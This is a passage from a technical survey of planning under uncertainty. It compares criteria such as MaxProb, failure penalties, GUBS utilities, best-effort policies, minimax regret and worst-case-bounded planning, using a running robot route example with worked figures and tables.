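A small battery has the same effect on the robot. Suppose all three routes are open but the robot has only 3 units of charge, too few for the detour. In the worst case, trying the ramp three times succeeds with probability 0.271, and taking the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.9. The best plan is to try the ramp twice and then take the shortcut. It fails only if all three attempts fail, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, so it succeeds with probability 0.919. To find this plan, the planner has to treat the remaining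 charge as part of the state.

### Maximising the probability of arrival

The simplest remedy is to look for the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal, an objective known as MaxProb. With uncertainty sets, the planner instead maximizes the worst-case probability, using the robust value iteration described earlier. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) gives a minimal example. One action reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and another with probability 3/4, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. Expected cost doesn't distinguish between the two actions, but MaxProb picks the second.

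MaxProb doesn't fit the SSP model, because an agent can go round in circles without penalty. If a planner starts with an estimate of 1 for every state, the estimate for D stays at 1, as the upper bounds described earlier can, and the shortcut looks certain to succeed. Kolobov and colleagues therefore use a method that finds such traps and corrects their values.

Sometimes a planner only needs to determine whether the probability of reaching the goal exceeds a threshold. Steinmetz and colleagues give the example of testing whether an attacker can reach a server holding customer data with a probability above 0.01. The planner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability and stops as soon as either bound is enough to give the answer.

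MaxProb's weakness is that it ignores cost. When the ramp and the detour are both open, each reaches the goal with probability 1, so MaxProb ranks them equally. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* gives a second example, in which one action reaches the goal in a single step and another reaches it through a chain of k states, both with certainty. MaxProb ranks these two actions equally however large k is.

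### Probability first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues propose using cost to break such ties. Among the plans with the highest probability of success, the planner picks the one with the lowest expected cost, counting only the attempts that reach the goal. The method is meant for problems such as climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of a fatal accident and the climbers would not accept any price for their lives.

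The calculation has two stages. The first computes the highest probability of success P*(s) for every state and keeps only the actions that achieve it. The second solves an ordinary SSP with the dead ends removed and each remaining probability changed to

P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) / P*(s),

which is the probability of moving to s′ given that the journey will succeed. For the shortcut with q = 0.9, the probability of moving to G becomes 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1, and the expected cost is 1.

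This cost excludes whatever the agent incurs on journeys that fail. Suppose two routes each succeed with probability 0.9 and have a cost of 2 when they do. A robot that fails on the first route falls at the first step, after a cost of 1, while a robot that fails on the second falls after a cost of 50. The two routes tie under this rule. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the cost of a failed journey up to the point where the goal is out of reach. Under that variant, the expected costs are 1.9 and 6.8, so the planner picks the first route.

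Neither version lets a large saving in cost make up for a small loss of probability. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that the planner will accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their example, a walker wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. The walker can swim, with a 20% chance at each stroke of drifting one metre downstream, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. If a crossing takes four successful strokes, a swimmer who starts ten metres above the waterfall drowns only when ten strokes fail before four succeed, which happens about once in 62,000 attempts. The rule still sends the walker to the bridge, and would do so even if the bridge were ten times as far away.

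### Putting a price on failure

A planner can weigh cost against probability if failure has a finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of a fan who remembers a concert in another city only on the day it happens. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the fan should take the cheap flight.

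Charging a penalty K on arrival in a dead end seems the obvious method, but it can make a hopeful state look worse than a hopeless one. Suppose K is 30, and in some state the only action costs 3.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 3.1 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.1, which is more than the cost of being in the dead end already. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state by paying K. In a robust planner, the equation becomes

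J(s) = min( K, min over a of [ c(s, a) + max over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) J(s′) ] ).

This is an ordinary robust SSP with one more action, "give up", which always ends the journey at cost K. Every state now has a finite cost, and the usual methods apply.

With only the shortcut open, the robot's worst-case cost is 1 + 0.1K, so it should go whenever K is above about 1.1. If the detour reopens at its cost of 4, the robust planner prefers the shortcut whenever 1 + 0.1K < 4, or K < 30. Someone who enters K = 20 has therefore accepted, perhaps without noticing, a 10% risk of losing the robot to save 3 units. A less cautious planner that assumes q = 0.99 instead of the worst case would prefer the shortcut for any K below 300.

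Discounting multiplies a cost that falls t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so choosing γ also sets a penalty implicitly. Waiting in D forever then has the finite cost γ/(1 − γ), counted from S, which acts as the penalty. This penalty is 19 at γ = 0.95, where the robot takes the shortcut, and 99 at γ = 0.99, where it takes the detour.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold above which any finite penalty for failure gives the same plans as ranking by probability of success first. If the penalty is too low, plans with very different chances of success can tie. In their example, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, though 500 was high enough in all their test problems.

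Freire and Delgado prove that no single value of K is high enough for every problem. If the robot's detour cost 400, a planner with K = 500 would take the shortcut, whose worst-case cost is 51. It would choose the detour only if K exceeded 3,990. Using a fixed value is still common. For example, *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) gives the crash state of its navigation problem a fixed final cost.

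### Building the trade into a utility function

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each journey a utility and ranks plans by expected utility. A journey with total cost C has the utility

U = u(C) + K_g if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not.

The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between a lowest and a highest value. If the constant K_g is larger than the difference between them, every journey that reaches the goal is better than every journey that doesn't, whatever they cost. The planner can still trade the probability of reaching the goal against cost, because a plan is a mixture of journeys.

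In their tests, Freire and Delgado used u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which falls from 1 towards 0 as C grows. The detour then has a utility of 0.67 + K_g. The shortcut's utility in its worst case, q = 0.9, is 0.9 × (0.90 + K_g) = 0.81 + 0.9K_g, because a robot stuck in D accumulates cost forever, which makes u equal to 0. The planner chooses the shortcut if K_g is below about 1.44.

The table compares the criteria with the shortcut and the detour open and the ramp closed.

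| Criterion | Choice if the detour costs 4 | Choice if the detour costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | Detour | Detour |
| Probability first, then cost | Detour | Detour |
| Penalty K = 20 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Penalty K = 500 | Detour | Shortcut |
| GUBS, K_g = 1.2 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| GUBS, K_g = 2 | Detour | Shortcut |
| GUBS, K_g = 9 | Detour | Detour |

With a penalty, a sufficiently expensive detour always makes the shortcut the better choice. With GUBS, there is a limit to the risk that any saving can justify. Freire and Delgado prove that a plan with probability of success P′ can beat a more reliable plan with probability P only if

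P′/P > K_g / (K_g + u_max − u_min).

In this example u_max − u_min is 1, so K_g = 9 means that no saving justifies a 10% risk of failure when another route is sure to reach the goal. The designers have to choose this limit and the shape of u, but they can set the limit before they know the map.

This approach makes the plan more complicated, because the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. With K_g = 1.2, a robot that starts at S takes the shortcut, but one that reaches S after accumulating a cost of 5 takes the detour. The curve u flattens as cost accumulates, so the 3 units that the shortcut saves matter less to the second robot, while the goal is worth as much as before. The planner therefore has to add the accumulated cost to the state. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, which continues this work, calls such policies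 undesirable even though it regards the underlying theory as sound.

### Doing one's best against an opponent

A FOND planner has no probabilities or costs by which to compare policies, but it can still use dominance, a notion from game theory, to rule out those that are plainly worse than others. An environment strategy is a complete rule for which outcome each action will have, given everything that has happened so far. One policy dominates another if it reaches the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and strictly dominates it if it also succeeds against at least one more. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it.

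If the robot can either stay at S or take the shortcut, a best-effort planner chooses the shortcut. Staying never reaches G, whereas the shortcut reaches G in every environment that lets the robot through, so the shortcut strictly dominates staying.

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, illustrate the idea with a robot that must build an arch from blocks that a person can also move. (LTLf is a temporal logic for tasks that end.) The person can always take the arch apart, so no strong plan exists. A robot following a best-effort plan still tries to build the arch, and it succeeds if the person helps or makes a mistake.

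Best-effort policies always exist, and if a strong plan exists, the best-effort policies are exactly the strong plans. Aminof and colleagues give a simple method in *FONDANT* for building a best-effort policy.

1. Compute the states from which a strong plan exists, by the backward computation described earlier, and follow the strong plan there.
2. Compute the states from which a weak plan exists, by the same method but adding a state as soon as one outcome of one of its actions is in the set. Follow the weak plan in those states that step 1 left out.
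3. In all other states, take any available action.

The first step matters because a weak plan may take needless risks. Suppose the shortcut had a third possible outcome, a ledge where the robot could either walk safely to G or jump and land in G or D. A weak plan could have the robot jump. Under the recipe it walks, because a strong plan exists from the ledge even though none exists from S.

Under this kind of dominance, a plan that looks reckless can also count as best-effort. Suppose the ramp reopens beside the shortcut and the detour stays closed. No strong plan exists, and both the ramp and the shortcut are best-effort. The ramp doesn't dominate the shortcut, because an environment could make the robot slide back every time on the ramp but let it through the shortcut. This is reasonable if an opponent controls the ramp, but if the slides happen by chance, the robot should keep trying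 the ramp.

### Doing one's best when outcomes are random

For random outcomes, Aminof and colleagues define stochastic best-effort policies in *Beyond strong-cyclic* (2022). After any sequence of events, a policy falls into one of three classes, according to whether its probability of reaching the goal from there is 1, 0 or something in between. A policy is stochastic best-effort if, after every sequence of events it can lead to, it is in the best class that any policy could achieve at that point. When the ramp and the shortcut are both open, the ramp leads to the goal with probability 1 and the shortcut with a probability between 0 and 1, so only the ramp qualifies.

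Their example is an agent in a casino that wants to win a bet. Someone offers it money that it can use only to place one of two bets. Each bet has some chance of winning, but the agent doesn't know either chance or which is larger, and it can't be certain of winning. It does know that refusing the money gives it no chance. A stochastic best-effort policy accepts the money and places either bet.

Stochastic best-effort policies always exist. If some policy reaches the goal almost surely, the stochastic best-effort policies are exactly the ones that do. Every policy that maximises the probability of success is also stochastic best-effort, because a policy that fell into a worse class than necessary after some sequence of events could raise its overall probability of success by switching to a better policy at that point.

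The converse fails, as the earlier example with success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 shows. Both actions are best-effort because both are in the middle class, but the action with probability 0.1 is not optimal. When the odds change over time, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can bet only once, and its chance of winning is 1/3 if it bets immediately, 2/5 after one step, 3/7 after two, and so on towards 1/2. Waiting one more step always improves the odds, but an agent that waits forever never wins. So no policy is optimal, though every policy that bets at some fixed time is stochastic best-effort.

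Under the same conditions as the earlier theorem about almost-sure plans, a policy that is stochastic best-effort in one model is stochastic best-effort in every model with the same support, meaning the same possible outcomes. Assigning equal probabilities and maximising the chance of success therefore also finds best-effort policies. If a modeller lists the possible outcomes correctly but gets their probabilities wrong, the plan that is optimal for the wrong probabilities is still best-effort under the true ones.

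A planner that relies more heavily on the probabilities can fail when they change. In *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning*, Camacho, Muise and McIlraith turned the FOND planner PRP into ProbPRP, which aims for a high probability of success. They compared it with RFF, which they had set to plan from each action's most likely outcome. When they lowered the chance of a flat tyre from 50% to 45% in the triangle tireworld problems, RFF's success rate dropped to 1% or below on problems 4 to 10, probably because a flat tyre no longer counted as a most likely outcome. ProbPRP still found strong cyclic plans.

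ProbPRP also handles unavoidable dead ends. PRP forbids every action that may lead to a dead end, so it would find no plan for the robot whose only route is the shortcut. ProbPRP keeps the best policy it has found and then searches once more without those prohibitions, so it would return the shortcut. It uses the probabilities to steer its search towards likely successes, but does not guarantee the best possible result. On three problems from a domain with exploding blocks, its plans succeeded in 54%, 60% and 59% of runs, compared with best possible success rates of 62%, 61% and 60%.

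### Two shortcuts with the same outcomes

The robust calculation is most useful where best-effort planning can no longer rank the plans. Suppose the robot has a second shortcut, whose probability of success lies in [0.5, 0.95], while that of the first lies in [0.9, 0.99]. Both have the outcome list {G, D}. Neither dominates the other, both are in the middle class, and both succeed with probability 0.5 if the planner gives all outcomes equal probabilities, so a FOND planner can pick either.

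The robust planner compares the worst-case probabilities of reaching the goal, 0.9 and 0.5, and takes the first shortcut. The second might be better, since the intervals overlap, but in that case taking the first lowers the robot's probability of reaching the goal by at most 0.05. Taking the second could lower it by as much as 0.49.

Robust plans can also tie if they have the same worst case. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses dominance to choose among them, as the next section explains.

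Modellers without intervals may still know that one shortcut is safer than the other, and they can express this by giving the planner several sets of assumptions. In *Effective Approach to LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Multi-Tier Environments*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) describe the environment in tiers, each allowing more outcomes than the last, and look for a policy that is best-effort in every tier. The first tier might describe normal conditions, under which the first shortcut always reaches G and the second may fail. In the second tier, both may fail. Because a strong plan exists in the first tier, a best-effort policy must be strong there, and only the first shortcut qualifies.

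### Several goals in order of ambition

The methods so far treat a journey as either a success or a failure. A robot that stays at S and a robot that is lost in D both count as failures, so MaxProb and best-effort planning would send the robot down a shortcut with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Designers who want the robot back can give the planner more than one goal.

De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, arrange goals in tiers, each requiring everything in the tier below and something more. At every moment, their adaptive policy guarantees the highest tier it can, whatever the environment does. Among the ways of doing so, it chooses one that keeps the highest possible further tier within reach if the environment cooperates.

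The robot's first tier could be to end the journey without ever entering D, and its second to also end at G. Staying at S guarantees the first tier and the shortcut would put it at risk, so the robot stays. If someone reopens the ramp, the robot can try it and give up after any number of slides, which keeps the first tier guaranteed and makes the second possible.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building. It must clean an office. It would be better if it also cleaned a laboratory, and better still if it cleaned the laboratory first. The laboratory lies behind gates that the building manager may close at any time, perhaps with the robot inside. The adaptive policy goes to the office by a route that avoids the gates, cleans it, and then goes on to the laboratory if the gates are open. A best-effort policy whose only goal is to clean the office might stop there. One whose only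 goal is to clean both rooms, in either order, might enter the laboratory first, get locked in and never clean the office.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an adaptive policy always exists. The computation needed to find one grows with the square of the number of tiers.

Some goals have no natural ranking. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) consider an example in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* where a robot wants to visit as many of five rooms as it can. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. On the other path, a switch that the robot doesn't control determines whether it can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

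If the robot's designers must promise in advance that it will visit particular rooms, the first path is better, since the second doesn't guarantee any single room. But the second path is better if they care only about how many rooms the robot has visited by the end, because it always visits two.

A third version recalculates the guaranteed number of goals as events unfold. After visiting Room 2, the robot may find that it can go on to Room 3, for a total of two rooms, or take a door to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three. A policy that only protects the number guaranteed at the start could choose either, but the third version takes the door. Cao and colleagues also allow each goal its own weight, so one important room can count for more than two minor ones. Somebody again has to supply these numbers, but they describe what the designers want, not how the world behaves.

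## What does a guarantee cost in average performance?

The robust planner sends the robot on the detour, which costs 4 on every journey. If p is really 0.5, the ramp would have cost 2 on average, so the guarantee adds 2 to the average cost. If p is 0.1, the ramp would have cost 10 on average, so the detour saves 6.

| True p | Ramp, average cost | Detour | Saving from the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
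| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 4 | −2.89 |

Whether the guarantee justifies the detour depends on how common bad ramps are, which an uncertainty set doesn't specify. If every ramp had either p = 0.1 or p = 0.5, the detour would be better on average only if more than a quarter of them were bad.

Qualitative planning gives no way to predict the premium. A strong planner always returns the detour, even if the detour costs 400 instead of 4. A strong cyclic planner that ignores costs may return either the detour or the other plan, perhaps depending on which action it examined first. The other plan costs 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.1.

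### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) objects that a plan made for the worst case often does poorly in most situations that could arise. Rectangularity makes this worse, as on the two windy ramps. Abate and colleagues add that the environment often isn't an opponent. For example, the wind around a drone doesn't depend on the drone's plan.

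Defenders of robust planning can reply that the pessimism comes from the set of probabilities. If nobody believes that p could be 0.1, the modeller should leave 0.1 out, and with [0.3, 0.9] the robust planner takes the ramp. If p really could be 0.1, the loss of 2 is necessary to protect against it. That loss can be large, though, as it was for Buffet and Aberdeen's skyscraper plan.

The reply addresses badly chosen sets, but part of the objection still holds. The ramp's worst-case cost depends only on the lower end of the interval, so a robust planner makes the same choice for [0.1, 0.11] as for [0.1, 0.9], even though the ramp is certainly bad in the first case and may be excellent in the second. Several methods therefore keep the set and change how the planner compares plans.

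### Comparing each plan with the best plan for each model

Minimax regret compares plans by their regret instead of their cost. A plan's regret under a given model is its expected cost minus the expected cost of the best plan for that model. The planner picks the plan whose largest regret over all the models in the set is smallest.

Suppose further trials on the ramp have raised the lower end of the interval to 0.15.

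| True p | Cost of the best plan | Regret of the ramp | Regret of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0 | 2.89 |

A planner that minimises worst-case cost takes the detour, because the detour's worst-case cost is 4 and the ramp's is 6.67. A planner that minimises the largest regret takes the ramp, because the ramp's largest regret is 2.67 and the detour's is 2.89. With the original interval, [0.1, 0.9], the ramp's largest regret is 6 and both planners take the detour. As the lower end of the interval rises, the regret planner switches to the ramp at about 0.145 and the worst-case planner at 0.25.

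The upper end of the interval now matters too. If the interval is [0.15, 0.5], the detour's regret is at most 2, and the regret planner chooses the detour again.

Regret also has a drawback, because the choice between two plans can depend on a third that the planner rejects. Suppose p lies in [0.15, 0.9] and the robot also had skates, which would take it to G at a cost of 1 if p is below 0.2 and at a cost of 20 otherwise. At p = 0.15 the best plan would then cost 1, and the ramp's regret would rise to 5.67. The detour's largest regret would be 3, and the skates' almost 19. The planner would therefore switch from the ramp to the detour, although neither of those plans has changed.

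Rigter and colleagues compute regret with an equation of the Bellman type. For each action they define a gap, which is the cost of taking the action once and then acting optimally, minus the cost of acting optimally from the start. A plan's regret is the sum of the gaps it can expect to incur:

reg(s) = gap(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′), where a is the plan's action in s.

At p = 0.15, trying the ramp once and then taking the detour costs 1 + 0.85 × 4 = 4.4 on average, which is 0.4 more than taking the detour immediately. The robot makes 6.67 attempts on average, so its regret is 6.67 × 0.4 ≈ 2.67.

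To find a plan, they let the environment choose the worst model at every step, as in robust value iteration, and they argue that the result is exact when the uncertainties are independent. This is true for the robot, which makes only one decision. With several decisions, the equation can give the wrong plan, because each gap is measured against the best plan for a single model, while the environment can use different models at different steps.

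Costs may also be uncertain in this framework. For example, a robot can go straight to the goal at a cost of either 2 or 100, or reach a junction at a cost of 1. From the junction, a sure road costs 5.6 and an uncertain road costs either 1 or 10. The equation selects the uncertain road because its largest gap at the junction is 4.4, against 4.6 for the sure road. Over the whole journey, however, the uncertain road can cost 11 when going straight would have cost 2, a regret of 9, while the sure road's regret never exceeds 4.6.

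In Rigter and colleagues' experiments, the uncertainties were linked. One task was to steer an underwater glider through part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The possible models were 12 hourly forecasts of the currents. An environment that could switch forecasts at every step would combine the worst current of each hour. They therefore let it switch only every n steps and had the planner plan n steps at a time. A larger n makes the estimate of regret more accurate but requires more computation.

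On the glider task, a rescue task and a medical one, their plans generally had a lower maximum regret than plans made for the worst-case cost or for an averaged model, and the results improved as n grew. An exact method for plans without memory or randomness also did well, but it found no solution to the medical problems within the 600-second limit. All these comparisons use maximum regret, the quantity their method minimises, so they don't measure how much time or energy the plan would save a glider's operator on an ordinary day.

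### Choosing between equally robust plans

Sometimes a planner can improve average performance without weakening the guarantee. If the lower end of the ramp's interval were exactly 0.25, the ramp and the detour would both have a worst-case cost of 4, and a robust planner might return either. But the ramp would cost less than the detour for every p above 0.25.

Abate and colleagues break such ties by dominance, as best-effort planners do, but they compare policies under the distributions in the uncertainty sets. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every such distribution and better under at least one. An optimal robust best-effort policy has the best possible worst case, and no other policy strictly dominates it.

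Their example has two states. The agent earns nothing in the first and 1 per step in the second, and a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. In the first state, action 1 leads to the second state with probability ξ and action 2 does so with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. From the second state, the agent returns to the first with probability 0.5. A policy is defined by β, the probability of choosing action 1. Solving the equations for the total expected reward from the first state gives these values.

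| ξ | Always action 1 (β = 1) | Always action 2 (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

In the worst case, ξ = 0, the agent never leaves the first state, so every policy earns 0 and a robust planner has no reason to prefer any of them. The policy β = 0 earns more than every other for any ξ above 0, so it is the only best-effort policy. (One caption in the paper names β = 1, but the equations and the text give β = 0.)

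The algorithm narrows down the candidates in stages.

1. Compute the policies with the best worst case. If there is only one, stop. Any policy that dominated it would have an equally good worst case, so there would have been two.
2. Otherwise, run value iteration again with only the tied actions, this time for the most favourable probabilities. If one policy is left, stop.
3. Otherwise, compare how quickly each remaining policy improves as the probabilities move away from the worst case, and keep the fastest. If policies still tie, keep those that lose least as the probabilities move away from the best case.

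In the example, stage 2 already selects β = 0. Stage 3 would also select it, because near ξ = 0 the reward grows by about 33 per unit of ξ under action 2 and by about 16 under action 1.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids where an agent could move in each direction by two actions. One action had a fixed probability of slipping. The other's probability lay in an interval with that value at its upper end, so it had the same worst case but was better otherwise. The program PRISM tended to keep whichever action came first in the model. On a grid of 10,000 states, it chose the better action in 21% of the states when the worse one was listed first and in 85% when the better one was. Adding stage 2 raised the figure to 100% in every test. The second run increased the total time from 48.9 to 54.4 seconds on one of the large grids and from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds on a small one. In tests of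 a separate program, comparing rates of improvement instead added less than 10% to the run time.

The extra performance takes little additional computation, but it is possible only when policies tie exactly for the best worst case. With p in [0.1, 0.9], the detour is the robot's only optimal robust policy, so the algorithm stops at stage 1 and the robot still incurs the extra cost of 2. Even with a lower end of 0.249, the ramp's worst-case cost would be 4.02, which is enough to break the tie. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the method to policies whose worst case is nearly optimal.

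### Using probabilities to choose among strong plans

Ties are much more common in FOND planning, where all strong plans with the same maximum number of steps count as equally good. *Strong Probabilistic Planning*, by Pereira, de Barros and Cozman, shows how much tied plans can differ in their average number of steps. Its example has six states and a known probability for every outcome. An ordinary probabilistic planner picks an action that reaches the goal in one step 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. A strong planner avoids that action, but it accepts six plans that each need at most four steps. The worst of them always takes four, while the best takes 2.26 on average.

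Pereira and colleagues' planner adds a comparison of expected values to the backward computation for strong plans. When several actions qualify a state to join the set, the planner computes each action's expected value from the values of the states that joined in earlier rounds and keeps the action with the best one. Later rounds never change these values, so a single pass is enough. Pereira and colleagues prove that the resulting plan has the shortest worst case of all strong plans and the best expected value among the plans that share this worst case.

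Putting the worst case ahead of the average can make average performance much worse. Suppose one action always reaches the goal in three steps, while another takes one step 95% of the time and four steps otherwise. The second averages 1.15 steps, but the planner rejects it because its worst case is one step longer. The method also can't improve the average at the ramp, where the detour is the only strong plan.

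### Improving a qualitative plan while time allows

Mausam and colleagues found that strong cyclic plans can have a much higher average cost than the optimal plan. Their program HybPlan combines MBP, the qualitative planner that stores sets of states as formulas, with GPT, which solves MDPs by labelled RTDP. GPT approaches the optimal plan, but for a long time its intermediate plans may contain loops that never reach the goal, which makes their expected cost infinite. MBP ignores costs and probabilities but quickly finds a plan that reaches the goal.

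HybPlan runs GPT for a short period, such as 25 seconds, and then builds a complete plan. In each state, it uses GPT's action if GPT has marked the state as solved or has updated it often enough, and MBP's action otherwise. If the combined plan contains a loop with no way out, HybPlan replaces an action in the loop with MBP's. It then estimates the plan's cost, keeps the best plan so far and runs GPT for another period. HybPlan starts with MBP's own plan and would end with an optimal one if it had unlimited time and memory.

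On six large problems, GPT ran out of memory before it finished. The table shows the expected cost of the best plan each program had found by then.

| Problem | GPT alone | MBP alone | HybPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 5 | 55.36 | 67.04 | 48.16 |
| Rover 2 | Infinite | 65.22 | 49.91 |
| Machine shop 9 | 143.95 | 66.50 | 48.49 |
| Machine shop 6 | Infinite | 71.56 | 71.56 |
| Elevators 14 | Infinite | 46.49 | 44.48 |
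| Elevators 15 | Infinite | 233.07 | 87.46 |

The qualitative plan cost 5% more than HybPlan's on one elevator problem and 166% more on the other, so a planner that ignores costs can produce slightly or much worse plans on problems of the same kind. The gap from the optimal plan may be larger, since HybPlan's plans are not necessarily optimal.

HybPlan can bound how far its plan is from the best. GPT's estimates never exceed the optimal cost, so if GPT's estimate is 40 and the combined plan costs 48, the plan costs at most 20% more than the best one. To save time, however, HybPlan estimates costs by simulating the plan, and a simulation could miss a rare loop, so the plan is no longer strictly guaranteed to reach the goal. Every plan in the experiments did reach it.

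HybPlan still needs exact probabilities to evaluate cost. If the modeller knows only probability intervals, robust LRTDP could replace GPT. The strong cyclic plan would still provide a finite worst-case cost to start from, as long as the probability of every listed outcome has a positive lower bound.

### Adding costs to planning without probabilities

Planners can also consider cost when nobody knows the probabilities. Tollund and Torralba (2026), in *Dominance Pruning and Heuristics in Optimal Adversarial Non-Deterministic Planning*, search for the policy with the lowest worst-case cost when an opponent picks the outcomes. Estimates from classical planning guide the search, and the planner discards states that are no better than others it has found. At the ramp, the planner chooses the detour, and if there were two detours it would choose the lower-cost one.

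*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) proves that, when every action has a positive cost, a plan's worst-case cost without probabilities is finite only if the plan has no reachable loop. Worst-case cost therefore can't rank plans with reachable loops, since it is infinite for all of them. The paper leaves expected cost aside because it would require probabilities and turn the problem into a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP).

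Their paper uses costs to judge whether an agent can undo an action. One example is a program that shops online for a user. Adding an item to the cart may fail because the item has sold out, but undoing either result costs only 1. If the program places an order and the item has already shipped, undoing the order means returning the item at a cost of 10, searching again and putting the item back in the cart, for a total of at least 12. Since adding the item may fail any number of times, the worst-case cost has no limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that such a program could act by itself when it can undo an action within a small guaranteed budget and ask a person first when it can't.

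*Cost-Optimal FOND Planning as Bi-Objective Best-First Search* (Scala, 2025) scores each plan by its best and worst cases (lower is better) and looks for plans that no other plan beats on one score without doing worse on the other. The detour scores 4 in both cases. The ramp scores 1 at best, but its worst-case score has no upper limit, so both plans remain and someone has to choose between them. The scores are little help in choosing, since a ramp that succeeds nine times in ten gets the same pair as one that succeeds once in a hundred.

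### A limit on every journey and a good average within it

Another approach is to set a limit that no journey may exceed, then find the plan with the best average among those that respect it. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) calls this beyond worst-case synthesis. It gives the example of a commuter who must be at work within 60 minutes, which *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) develops further.

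The car has the lowest average time, 33 minutes, but it takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which happens one time in ten. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. The train takes 37 minutes, including 2 minutes to reach the station, unless it is delayed. Each delay lasts 3 minutes, and the chance of another is always 10%, so in principle the delays could go on forever.

The best plan within the limit is to go to the station, wait through up to three delays, and then go home and cycle. The commuter arrives after 37 minutes with probability 90%, after 40 with probability 9%, after 43 with probability 0.9%, and otherwise after 2 + 9 + 2 + 45 = 58 minutes. The average is about 37.3 minutes. Waiting for a fourth delay would raise the longest journey to 61 minutes, above the limit. With the guarantee, the daily journey is therefore about 4 minutes longer on average than by car, whereas always cycling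 would make it 12 minutes longer.

To find such a plan, the planner adds the cost so far to the state and works in two stages.

1. It treats the outcomes as an opponent's choices and removes every action after which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching the goal within the limit.
2. It puts the probabilities back and finds the lowest expected cost using only the actions that are left.

The same method works for the robot. With a limit of 7, for example, it may try the ramp as long as the detour would still fit within the limit, which allows three attempts. The table gives the results for several limits.

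| Attempts before the detour | Highest cost of any journey | Average at p = 0.5 | Average at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.50 | 5.14 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.25 | 5.63 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.06 | 6.46 |
| No limit | None | 2 | 10 |

At p = 0.5, each extra attempt halves what remains of the premium. A single attempt cuts it from 2 to 1 and raises the highest possible cost from 4 to 5. If p is actually 0.1, the expected cost of the single-attempt plan is only 0.6 higher than the detour's. The single-attempt plan also has low regret. For every p in [0.1, 0.9], its expected cost is within 1 of the best plan's, while regret reaches 2.89 for the detour and 6 for the ramp. The robot needs memory to follow this plan, because its action at S depends on how often it has failed. Rigter and colleagues note that minimising regret may require memory or randomness when uncertainties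 are linked.

The limit holds if the list of outcomes is complete, whatever their probabilities. The probabilities affect only the average, so an error in them can worsen it but can't break the limit. Bruyère and colleagues even let the opponent choose outcomes to which the probability model gives zero probability, so a modeller could leave a very rare fault out of the average and still plan for it in the worst case.

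This approach requires a strong plan to fall back on. If the detour were closed, no limit would hold for every journey by the ramp, so the first stage would remove every action at S.

A planner can then ask for a limit that holds with a stated probability. Randour and colleagues consider a commuter who wants to arrive within 40 minutes at least 95% of the time. Waiting for the train as long as necessary gets the commuter there in time on 99% of journeys. The car takes too long in heavy traffic, and the bicycle always does. One plan can also meet several such demands. In another version, the commuter wants 80% of journeys to take at most 40 minutes and half of them to cost at most 10 dollars. The bus is cheap but leaves only 70% of the time, and the taxi is fast but expensive. Trying the bus once and taking the taxi if it doesn't leave satisfies both demands, though neither does alone.

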